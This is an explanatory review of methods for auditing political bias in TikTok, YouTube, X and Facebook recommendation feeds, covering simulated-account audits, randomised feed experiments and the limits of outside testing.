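A typical audit has five steps:

1. Researchers open new accounts on clean devices. The accounts are alike except for the trait under test.
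2. They train the accounts. One group watches or follows Democratic material, and the other watches or follows Republican material of similar popularity.
3. The accounts scroll through the feed and treat every item in the same way.
4. A program records each recommendation, and a classifier labels its politics.
5. The researchers compare the groups. If the feed treats them equally, Democratic-trained accounts get as much Democratic content as Republican-trained accounts get Republican content, and both get the same amount from the other side.

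Training a simulated account can fail, so careful auditors check that it worked before making comparisons. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu examined the videos TikTok recommended to their trained accounts and confirmed the intended lean in 17 accounts.

A real Republican's feed may be full of Republican videos because TikTok pushes them or because the user lingers on them and skips everything else. Passive scrolling removes this second cause, known as self-selection, because the simulated account watches every video for the same time. Talal Rahwan, who worked on the TikTok audit described below, told PsyPost that separating the platform's influence from users' choices had been a persistent problem in his team's earlier work on YouTube (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*).

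The drawback is that nobody uses TikTok like this. People skip, replay, like and search, and a feed that receives none of these signals may fall back on data about the typical viewer of the training channels. A fixed viewing time can also skew the results, because ten seconds is most of a short clip but a small part of a three-minute one, so the system could infer a taste for short videos. If one party's supporters make shorter videos, the account would seem to prefer that party.

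### TikTok before the 2024 election

Ibrahim and colleagues used this method to audit TikTok from late April to early November 2024. They explain the procedure in an earlier version of their paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025).

Each week the researchers set up 21 new accounts on 21 Samsung phones. Software gave each phone a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia, and private servers made its internet connection appear to come from the same state. Each state had three Democratic-trained and three Republican-trained accounts. The other three accounts were in Georgia and received no training.

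On the first day, a trained account watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party, for a minute each. After a day's pause, it moved to the "For You" feed, where it watched ten videos for up to ten seconds each, waited an hour and repeated the cycle for about six days. The team then reset the phone to factory settings and started over with a new account.

The researchers made 567 runs over 27 weeks, but only 323 were usable. TikTok suspended some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. The Texas phones were offline from late July through August, so there is no Texas data from the Democratic convention. These losses probably did not cause the gap between the parties, because the researchers paired Democratic- and Republican-trained accounts from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of videos from each.

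The usable accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts, and the majority label was used. On 500 transcripts that three political science students had also labelled, the models' majority label matched the students' on political stance 95.7% of the time. A score that gives more weight to rare categories was lower, at 0.78 out of 1.

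Only about a quarter of the recommendations had an English transcript, and roughly a fifth of the videos with transcripts were political, leaving about 50 classifiable political videos per account. The researchers also checked a sample of videos without transcripts and found no significant difference in partisan mix. They still missed messages in images, music and other languages.

### What the accounts received

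Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did from theirs. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points, the difference between two shares of political videos. Democratic-trained accounts saw attacks on their own side at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican-trained accounts. That difference of 8.4 percentage points is close to the 7.5 reported for opposing content, whereas a relative increase of only 7.5% would be hard to reconcile with more than twice the rate of attacks. On that reading, for every 100 political videos, a Republican-trained account saw 11 or 12 more from its own side than a Democratic-trained account saw from its own.

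If all these shares have the same denominator, attacks account for the whole 7.5-point gap. The share of videos praising the other party must then have been about 0.9 points higher for Republican-trained accounts. This agrees with Hazem Ibrahim's remark to Dolan that the skew came from attacks on Democrats, not from a general surplus of Republican content.

The imbalance was concentrated in Republican channels with large audiences. In the earlier version of the paper, Democratic-trained accounts received 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's videos, while Republican-trained accounts received 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos. Opposing videos were most common on immigration, crime and foreign policy for Democratic-trained accounts, and on abortion for Republican-trained accounts.

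The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own party or Trump. The researchers treat this as support for the audit, but it is weak evidence because the survey relied on users' impressions of what they had seen. Republicans may have remembered more good news in a year when their candidate was winning.

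### Whether popularity explains the gap

Republican videos might simply have been more popular, in which case a feed that promotes popular videos would favour them regardless of their politics. To test this, the researchers built counterfactual models, each of which calculates what a feed would show if it picked videos at random, with each video's chance proportional to some measure of engagement, such as likes.

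Suppose a pool contains 60 Democratic videos with 10,000 likes each and 40 Republican videos with 20,000 each. The Democratic videos have 600,000 likes in total and the Republican ones 800,000. A feed that picked videos in proportion to their likes would, on average, be 57% Republican and 43% Democratic, a skew of 14 points towards the Republicans. If the real feed skewed 20 points towards them, popularity would not explain the other six.

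The team built 48 models from 16 measures, including likes, comments, shares, plays and the number of followers a channel had. Each measure had three models, one that ignored a video's age and two that applied different penalties to older videos. None came close to the observed skew of about 20 points towards the Republicans, and most predicted a skew towards the Democrats.

Neither party's channels led on every measure. The 50 largest Republican channels in the sample had more followers than the 50 largest Democratic ones (87.3 million to 66.8 million), but the Democratic channels had more likes (2.6 billion to 1.78 billion).

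These models are good evidence against the idea that TikTok promotes whatever is most popular. They are weaker evidence against engagement as a cause, because a recommender can predict how a particular user will react. A video with few likes overall may hold the attention of people who watch Democratic politicians, perhaps because it annoys them, and only TikTok can measure that attention.

The researchers tried to address this in two ways. First, they checked whether Democrats comment on Republican videos more than Republicans comment on Democratic ones. They found no sign of this, as 10.3% of comments on Republican videos took the Democratic side, while 13.4% of comments on Democratic videos took the Republican side. But commenters are a small and unusual part of the audience, so people who watch without commenting may behave differently.

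Republican videos did better than Democratic ones on comments, likes, plays and shares, and the best combination of these four measures explained 5.7% of the gap. The researchers calculated that a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as that combination to explain the whole gap, which they consider unlikely. However, if the two sides differed only slightly on the public measures, a difference 9.4 times as large might not be extraordinary.

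Engagement counts also reflect earlier recommendations. If TikTok had already been promoting Republican videos, a model based on those counts would attribute part of the slant to the videos' popularity and underestimate the unexplained gap.

### Unequal training channels

The training material is a more serious problem. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but not by type. Nine of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to politicians or party organisations, such as Bernie Sanders and the Indiana House Democrats. Most of the Republican channels belonged to commentators and independent creators, such as Tucker Carlson and Ben Shapiro.

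People who watch members of Congress may be interested in politics generally and watch both sides, while fans of a partisan commentator may watch only one. If TikTok recommends what similar viewers watched, the Democratic-trained accounts would get less from their own side and more from the other, as the audit found. That pattern would reflect the kind of viewer each account resembled rather than its party. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges the imbalance between the two sides' training videos as a limitation. Training some accounts on independent Democratic creators would show how much this imbalance affects the results.

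Running more accounts would not solve this problem. Each account watched eight channels from a list of ten, so any two accounts with the same list had at least six channels in common. The audit gives a precise estimate of how TikTok treated people who watched those channels, but a less certain one of how it treated Democrats and Republicans.

Republican-trained accounts also watched fewer training videos than Democratic-trained ones, about 314 on average compared with 365, because some Republican channels had posted fewer than 50 videos. This probably did not cause the result, since less training should have given the Republican-trained accounts less content from their own side. The researchers also adjusted for the difference.

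The supply of videos on TikTok may also have been uneven. Of the distinct videos the researchers classified, 1,949 attacked Democrats and 1,177 attacked Republicans. If TikTok had recommended the same fraction of each, Democratic-trained accounts would have seen attacks on their side about 1.7 times as often as Republican-trained accounts saw attacks on theirs. The actual ratio was 2.4, so supply seems to explain only part of the gap. This check is rough because the researchers could count only videos that TikTok had recommended to their accounts, not everything uploaded.

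As the researchers acknowledge, the audit cannot show intent. It also measured exposure, so it cannot show whether the videos changed anyone's opinion.

### Changes over time and in the comments

An account that exists for a week shows only how TikTok treats new users. Even within that week, political videos became much more common right after training and then grew rarer, though they remained far more common than in the untrained accounts' feeds. The gap between the parties might be wider or narrower after several months.

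The feeds also became more partisan as the election approached, especially for Republican-trained accounts. The accounts cannot have caused this drift, because the team replaced them every week. Creators may have posted more partisan videos, other users may have watched more of them, or TikTok may have changed its system. An audit run only in May would have reported a smaller lean than one run only in October.

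Recording only the videos also misses part of what users see, because TikTok chooses which comments appear under each one. Two people watching the same video may therefore see different comments. Yan and Wu recorded the comments shown to their 17 partisan accounts and to five new accounts under 65 politically neutral videos. Because every account saw the same videos, a consistent difference between left- and right-trained accounts would point to the way TikTok personalises comments. An audit that labels only transcripts would miss any such difference, since it would classify all 65 videos as neutral.

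### Two audits of YouTube

Several members of the TikTok team had earlier audited YouTube and found the opposite lean. For *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), they created 360 accounts in six political groups, from "Far Left" to "Far Right". Each account watched 30 videos from its own group, then 30 from an assigned group, which was sometimes the same one. It then watched 30 more videos, choosing the top recommendation each time. After every video, the researchers recorded the first 20 recommendations on the homepage.

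The homepage tended to move accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. After a single left-wing video, 78% of the classified recommendations were also left-wing. The figure was 50% for far-right videos and 43% for far-left videos.

YouTube's recommendations also leaned left before an account had watched anything. Of the news and political videos recommended to new accounts, 51% were centrist, 42% left-wing and 6% right-wing. These videos made up only 3% of the recommendations to the 272 accounts. That is about 160 videos, some of which were probably repeats.

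Left-wing videos made up a larger share of the homepages of new YouTube accounts than of a collection of 11.5 million classified videos. But left-wing videos also had the most views of any group in that collection, so a homepage that promotes widely watched videos would lean left even if political leaning played no part in the selection. The YouTube comparison did not test this kind of explanation, as the TikTok audit did with its 48 models.

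Another team reached the opposite conclusion about the same site. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* reports signs of a right-wing bias. Its simulated users always followed the "up next" recommendation beside each video. The most right-wing users received more videos matching their politics than any other group did, and moderate users received more right-leaning videos than moderate or left-leaning videos.

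These findings are compatible because the homepage and the "up next" list are different products and may use different signals. The two teams also trained their accounts differently. Neither result represents YouTube as a whole.

### Following and recommending on X

Feeds on X are harder to test because they also depend on whom a user chooses to follow. A user who follows only Republicans will see mostly Republican posts even if the ranking is perfectly balanced. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) therefore focused on posts from accounts that a user does not follow. These posts made up more than half of the feeds of the study's simulated partisan accounts.

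Researchers ran 120 simulated accounts in the weeks around the 2024 US election and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced selection, and 30 followed nobody. None of the accounts liked or shared anything.

Researchers often compare a ranked feed with the same posts in chronological order, but that works only for accounts the user follows. Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as their baseline instead. For each author whose posts appeared, they calculated

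amplification = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) / (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

Exposure is the number of appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top. An author with an exposure of 5 in right-leaning feeds and 2 in balanced ones has an amplification of (5 + 1)/(2 + 1) − 1, or 100%. Adding 1 to each exposure avoids division by zero, but it also hides differences between rarely seen authors. An author with exposures of 0.5 and 0.2 scores only 25%, although the ratio between the two feeds is the same.

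Left- and right-leaning accounts were both shown authors who shared their politics more often, and opposing authors less often, than balanced accounts were. A few very popular authors received a large share of the exposure in every group, and that share was largest in the right-leaning group.

X showed a right-leaning feed to the accounts that followed nobody. This is the study's clearest evidence of a default slant, because these accounts had given X no political information, but it doesn't show whether the ranking caused the slant. The posts available on X may have leaned right, and if a few authors dominate new users' feeds, the slant may depend on those authors' politics. Thirty accounts that see many of the same posts also provide much less information than 30 independent ones.

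Other work gives the result some support. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, cites research that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors in the site's ranked feed. It also cites a 2021 audit in which the ranked feed showed simulated users more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources.

A recommender can also influence whom people follow. An audit from the 2022 midterm elections examined this effect in Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. Some simulated accounts built their networks with the suggestions and others without them. If both groups start by following the same politicians, comparing their later networks separates the recommender's effect from the effect of those initial choices. An audit that fixes the list of followed accounts, as Ye and colleagues' did, cannot detect the recommender's effect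 on whom people follow.

### Why the audits point in different directions

| Audit | What the accounts did | Compared with | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2024 | Watched one party's videos, then scrolled | The other party's accounts | Republican |
| YouTube homepage, 2022–23 | Nothing yet (new accounts) | A large collection of videos | Left |
| YouTube "up next" | Followed every recommendation | Other political groups | Right |
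| X, 2024 | Followed nobody | An even split between left and right | Right |

The audits do not support a general claim that recommendation systems favour the left or the right. Each finding applies to one product at one time, and companies change their systems often. For example, Ye and colleagues tested a different ranking model from the one X released in May 2026.

Auditors using different baselines could reach opposite conclusions about the same feed. Suppose a feed shows new users 40% left-leaning and 10% right-leaning political videos, with the rest neutral. After training, left-leaning users get 60% from their own side and 20% from the other, while right-leaning users get 75% and 5%. An auditor who tests new accounts will report that the feed leans left, but one who compares the trained groups will report that it leans right, because right-leaning users get more of their own side's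 videos and fewer of their opponents'.

Many of the same researchers ran the TikTok and YouTube audits, using simulated accounts on Android phones, and found a Republican lean on TikTok and a left-wing lean on YouTube. These opposite results make it less likely that the researchers' own politics or a general flaw in simulated accounts determined the direction, since either would probably have tilted both results the same way. A flaw specific to one audit, such as the unequal training channels on TikTok, remains possible.

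The two studies cannot show whether TikTok's recommendations lean further right than YouTube's, because they took place about 16 months apart and used different training, labels and baselines. To compare the platforms, researchers would have to run matching accounts on both in the same weeks and label all the videos with the same classifier. Ibrahim told Dolan that his team wants to compare platforms and to combine simulated accounts with data from real users.

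## Testing recommendation feeds with real users

Researchers can use simulated accounts to record what a feed recommends, but they need real users to measure how the feed affects opinions. Real users' feeds also reflect their own choices.

In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used "Following" were more likely than "For You" users to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). If the two groups also differed in their politics, simply comparing them could not show whether the feed had caused the difference.

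A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning feeds to users at random. In large groups, this roughly balances education, age, political views and traits that nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups comes from the feed or from chance.

### The intention-to-treat effect

Some participants won't use the feed they are assigned. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because the people who abandon a feed may be the ones who dislike its politics. Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whichever feed they used. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the intention-to-treat effect.

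Suppose using the algorithm raises a person's score on some scale by 10 points. Of 100 people assigned to the algorithm, 85 use it, and of 100 assigned to the chronological feed, 15 use the algorithm anyway. The group averages differ by 8.5 − 1.5 = 7 points. Dividing 7 by the difference in actual use (0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70) gives the 10-point effect on people who follow their assignment.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

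Gauthier and colleagues worked with the polling company YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after. The researchers didn't need X's help, because any user could switch between the feeds.

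Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some of the other 3,759. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected people compared with those who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
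|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile.

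Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the data rule out a shift back of 0.12.

Neither change had a detectable effect on whether people identified as Democrats or Republicans, or on their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Seven weeks on the feed did change some of their opinions about the news.

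### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds, and to upload the file. This method is a form of data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of what a platform shows them. Since each pair of feeds came from the same person, the researchers could see what the algorithm added and removed.

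News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feeds to 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Both feeds contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because more of the participants were Democrats, so the algorithm's lean to the right can be seen only by comparing the two feeds.

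The researchers also looked up which accounts 2,387 participants followed, with their permission. Some of these participants had run the extension too. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were especially likely to have added conservative activists. The accounts they added also appear in their chronological feeds, where conservative accounts' share of posts was 9.0 points higher than for people who had stayed on that feed throughout.

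A user who turns the algorithm off still follows some of the accounts it promoted. Long-term users of the algorithmic feed had presumably followed such accounts long before the experiment, which would explain why turning it off made no difference to them.

This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The comparison of followed accounts also rests on only 556 former users of the chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. The researchers reweighted the sample to match the two groups on age, education and similar traits, and the results held, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

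### How far the X result reaches

The effect of switching the algorithm on is uncertain because fewer than a quarter of participants could provide evidence of it. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test subgroups reliably.

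Partial compliance makes the estimate too low, if anything. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed, and the extension confirmed this for 89% of those who ran it. If 85% of both groups complied, the effect on people who followed their assignment would be about 0.17 standard deviations (0.12 / 0.70).

The study covers only active American users of X in one summer, a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. X has since replaced its ranking model. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría adds that seven weeks cannot show what years of exposure would do.

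### Where the lean may come from

Before Musk bought Twitter, the company and academic partners randomly gave about two million users a chronological feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, they found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Gauthier and colleagues date the feeds in that study to 2016, when Twitter introduced the algorithm. The study measured whose posts reached users but did not measure how those posts affected their opinions.

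*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* also tries to explain the lean, using the chronological and algorithmic feeds of 806 real users in February 2023, after Musk took over Twitter. In a subset with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning users, Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The algorithm increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones, even in Democrats' feeds. But the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Musk replied to or reposted it.

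The algorithm may therefore have rewarded behaviour that was more common on the right, without directly using anyone's politics. But the adjustment is open to dispute, as with delivery speed on Amazon. If Musk replies mostly to one side, adjusting for his replies removes part of the political slant from the result.

The same paired feeds also show how users react to individual posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), people tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts the algorithm had selected than after reading posts from the chronological feed. Users reported these reactions right after reading, so the effects may not last.

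### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest earlier experiments, which academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election, found no significant effect on attitudes. In one, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet affective polarisation, disagreement on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

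*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether echo chambers polarise people. For some of the 23,377 participants, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures. Another experiment removed reshared posts and also found no effect on polarisation.

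These findings conflict less with the X study than they seem to. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were already used to it, and doing the same on X had no effect on attitudes either. Neither study found a change in affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the shift Gauthier and colleagues found in opinions on policy and news, but they could have missed a slightly smaller effect.

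### The dispute over the control group

The control group in such an experiment should show what the normal feed does. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook's feed was not normal during the experiment. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit misinformation around the election, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after the vote.

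This affects one of the experiment's best-known findings, that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. If the temporary emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, they explain almost half of this gap. Without them, the algorithmic feed's share would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22% smaller. The measures probably explain less, because the drop began on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of false election stories could have affected the estimate.

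It is less clear how this affects the attitude results. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so its results may not apply to the version people used in other years. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a news report of Meta's reply. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. The reply addresses the charge of interference, but the study still lacked a normal control group.

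The terms of the collaboration support that reply. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say on the text. But the academics still depended on Meta for the feed they were studying, and Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced their independence. Iyer reports that Wagner also called the studies rigorous and transparent.

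### Reordering a feed from the browser

Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help, using a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). The extension sent each user's feed to a server, where a language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back, which added a delay of about three seconds when the user first opened it.

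The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left feeds unchanged for the first three. One part pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut users' exposure to them by 91%. The other inserted extra flagged posts, taken from other participants' feeds because the researchers had no access to X's full supply of posts. Each part had its own control group.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings were 2.1 points warmer when participants saw fewer flagged posts and 2.5 points colder when they saw more. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because ratings moved in opposite directions in two separate experiments. Three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers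 wanted.

The experiment shows that this kind of post affects how people feel about the other side. It doesn't measure any lean in X's algorithm, because every group started from the feed X had already ranked. To find out whether X promotes these posts, an auditor would need to compare the ranked feed with another, such as a chronological feed.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reliable outlets. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The Meta experiments would probably have missed an effect that small, since their margin of error on this measure was about 0.03.

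The result is also fragile. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it was significant at the 5% level but would probably fail a Bonferroni correction. The finding has some support because all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for inclusion, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

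Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If the increase on X holds up, X's own ranking was not the best one for keeping these users on the site, so a platform could sometimes change its feed without losing engagement.

### Who has to cooperate

| Arrangement | What researchers can change | What they can measure | Whose cooperation they need |
|---|---|---|---|
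| Inside the company (Twitter's own study) | The ranking itself | Reach across millions of accounts | The company's |
| With the company (Guess and colleagues, Nyhan and colleagues) | The ranking, within limits the company accepts | Exposure, behaviour and attitudes | The company's and the users' |
| Without it, using a feed setting (Gauthier and colleagues) | Only what the setting allows | Attitudes, plus feeds and followed accounts that users share | The users' |
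| Without it, using an extension (Piccardi and colleagues, Stray and colleagues) | Posts shown in a desktop browser | Attitudes, and what users see and do in that browser | The users' |

Companies rarely agree to experiments, and a later change to the platform can make the results obsolete. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the Meta project, and Jenny Allen make both points in a commentary summarised in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), and they present the browser extension as a possible solution. An independent team can repeat its test whenever it has the money and publish without asking anyone. But it still relies on the platform to keep offering a chronological feed or to keep its pages readable by an extension.

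Independent teams also miss most phone use because these extensions run only on computers. Stray and colleagues say that most social media use is on mobile devices, which probably makes their estimates too small. Few people donate data this way. Only 599 of Gauthier and colleagues' 4,965 participants ran the extension at the end of the study, even for extra pay, while almost half agreed without extra pay to let the researchers look up the accounts they followed. People willing to install a researcher's software may not have typical feeds. Legal rights to platform data could fill some of these gaps.

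All these experiments also share a limit that better access alone would not remove. They change the feeds of some users, while friends, journalists and politicians keep writing posts suited to the old algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but are a poor way to study the polarisation of a whole society. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives a possible example, finding that a chronological feed makes the debate as a whole less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues saw no change in individuals' polarisation. If a ranking rule rewards angry posts, politicians may write more of them, and those posts will reach both the treatment and control groups. A company could test for this by changing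 the feed for entire regions and comparing them with others.

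## Why tests from outside can miss or misstate a slant

An outside auditor tests the version of a system that the company is running at the time, through the channels the company leaves open. The version and the channel can each distort the result, even when the auditor samples well and chooses a sensible baseline.

### Results that expire

Companies retrain ranking models, adjust settings and try out features on some users, often without announcing it. Meta changed Facebook's feed during the 2020 election experiments, for example. If an auditor tests Democratic accounts in May and Republican ones in October, a change made in the meantime will look like a difference in how the system treats the two parties. Running both groups at the same time, as the TikTok team did, largely removes this error.

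An average over the whole study can still mislead. If a feed favours one party by ten points in the first half and treats both alike in the second, the average lean will be five points, which was not the actual lean on any day. Repeating a fixed set of queries throughout the study helps the auditor find when the change happened.

Even a sound result may describe a system that no longer exists. Bekavac and Mayer published their audit of X's code in November 2026, but it covers the 2025 version, and X had since released a new ranking system. They tied every claim to one archived copy of the code, so anyone can still check their work. Nobody outside the company can archive a live feed in this way, so another team can only run the test again and see whether the slant is still there.

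### More kinds of user than anyone can test

A personalised feed may respond to many traits, such as a user's age, location, language and viewing history. Ten traits with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 profiles. At the TikTok audit's pace of 21 accounts a week, testing each profile once would take about 54 years, or about 95 years if only 57% of runs were usable, as in that audit. One account per profile would also be too few to tell a slant from chance.

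If the effects of the ten traits simply add up, a careful design can estimate all of them with only 27 profiles. Each value of a trait appears in nine profiles, and each pair of values from two different traits appears together in three, so the auditor can separate one trait's effect from another's. But this design can miss an effect that depends on a combination of traits. For example, a feed might show hostile videos only to young women in rural areas, and the 27 profiles may not include a young rural woman.

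An auditor who tests 1,000 of the 59,049 profiles at random and finds none treated unfairly can be 95% confident that fewer than about 175 profiles are treated unfairly, assuming the test never misses one. Those 175 would be about 0.3% of the profiles, but they could describe a large share of a platform's real users.

The auditor also has to decide how to train each account and which recommendations to follow. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* that valid conclusions about YouTube depend on many such decisions, each with its own drawbacks.

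### Accounts that get blocked

Platforms look for automated accounts to stop spam and fake engagement, and an auditor's simulated accounts are automated too. According to *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which prevented the team from studying the period after the election. The audit therefore cannot show whether the skew towards Republicans outlasted the campaign.

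A platform can bias an audit's result by suspending only some of the test accounts. If it mostly suspends those that watch the most political videos, the feed will look milder than it is. If it suspends more of one party's accounts, the two groups are no longer comparable. Auditors can report how many accounts each group lost and compare only matched pairs of remaining accounts, but they still won't know what the lost accounts would have been shown.

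A platform could agree to leave registered audit accounts alone, but it would then know which accounts belonged to the auditor and could treat them differently.

### Official data that thins out

Some platforms let researchers search their records through an API, so they don't need to simulate accounts. In *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina tested the search function of YouTube's API, which researchers in many fields have used. Starting in April 2024, they ran the same eleven searches every week for six months, asking for up to 500 videos for each day since mid-October 2023.

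For "Ukraine war" and "Mukbang" (videos of people eating, often large amounts), the API returned about 450 videos a day for the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer a day for anything older. These drops moved forward with the date of the search, so they came from the API and not from how much people had posted. Most or all of the missing videos were still on YouTube.

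The team also searched repeatedly for videos from the month before the June 2024 European Parliament election. The table shows how many results mentioned the subject in their title, description or tags.

| Date of search | Videos found | Loss since first search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 2,105 | |
| 15 July | 1,246 | 41% |
| 19 August | 500 | 76% |
| 28 October | 485 | 77% |

Popular videos also disappeared from the results. Of the ten most viewed videos in the first search, nine still turned up five weeks later, but only five did in the searches after that.

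Results for the same dates also changed from week to week. A search for mukbang videos from one week in May returned 2,407. A week later, the same search returned only 775 of those, along with 1,510 others. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical queries over 12 weeks and also found highly inconsistent results, which seemed partly random.

The two studies differ on which videos go missing. Efstratiou suggests that the API may favour shorter and more popular videos, but Rieder and colleagues found no link with views or engagement in their election case. An auditor therefore can't easily correct for the gaps.

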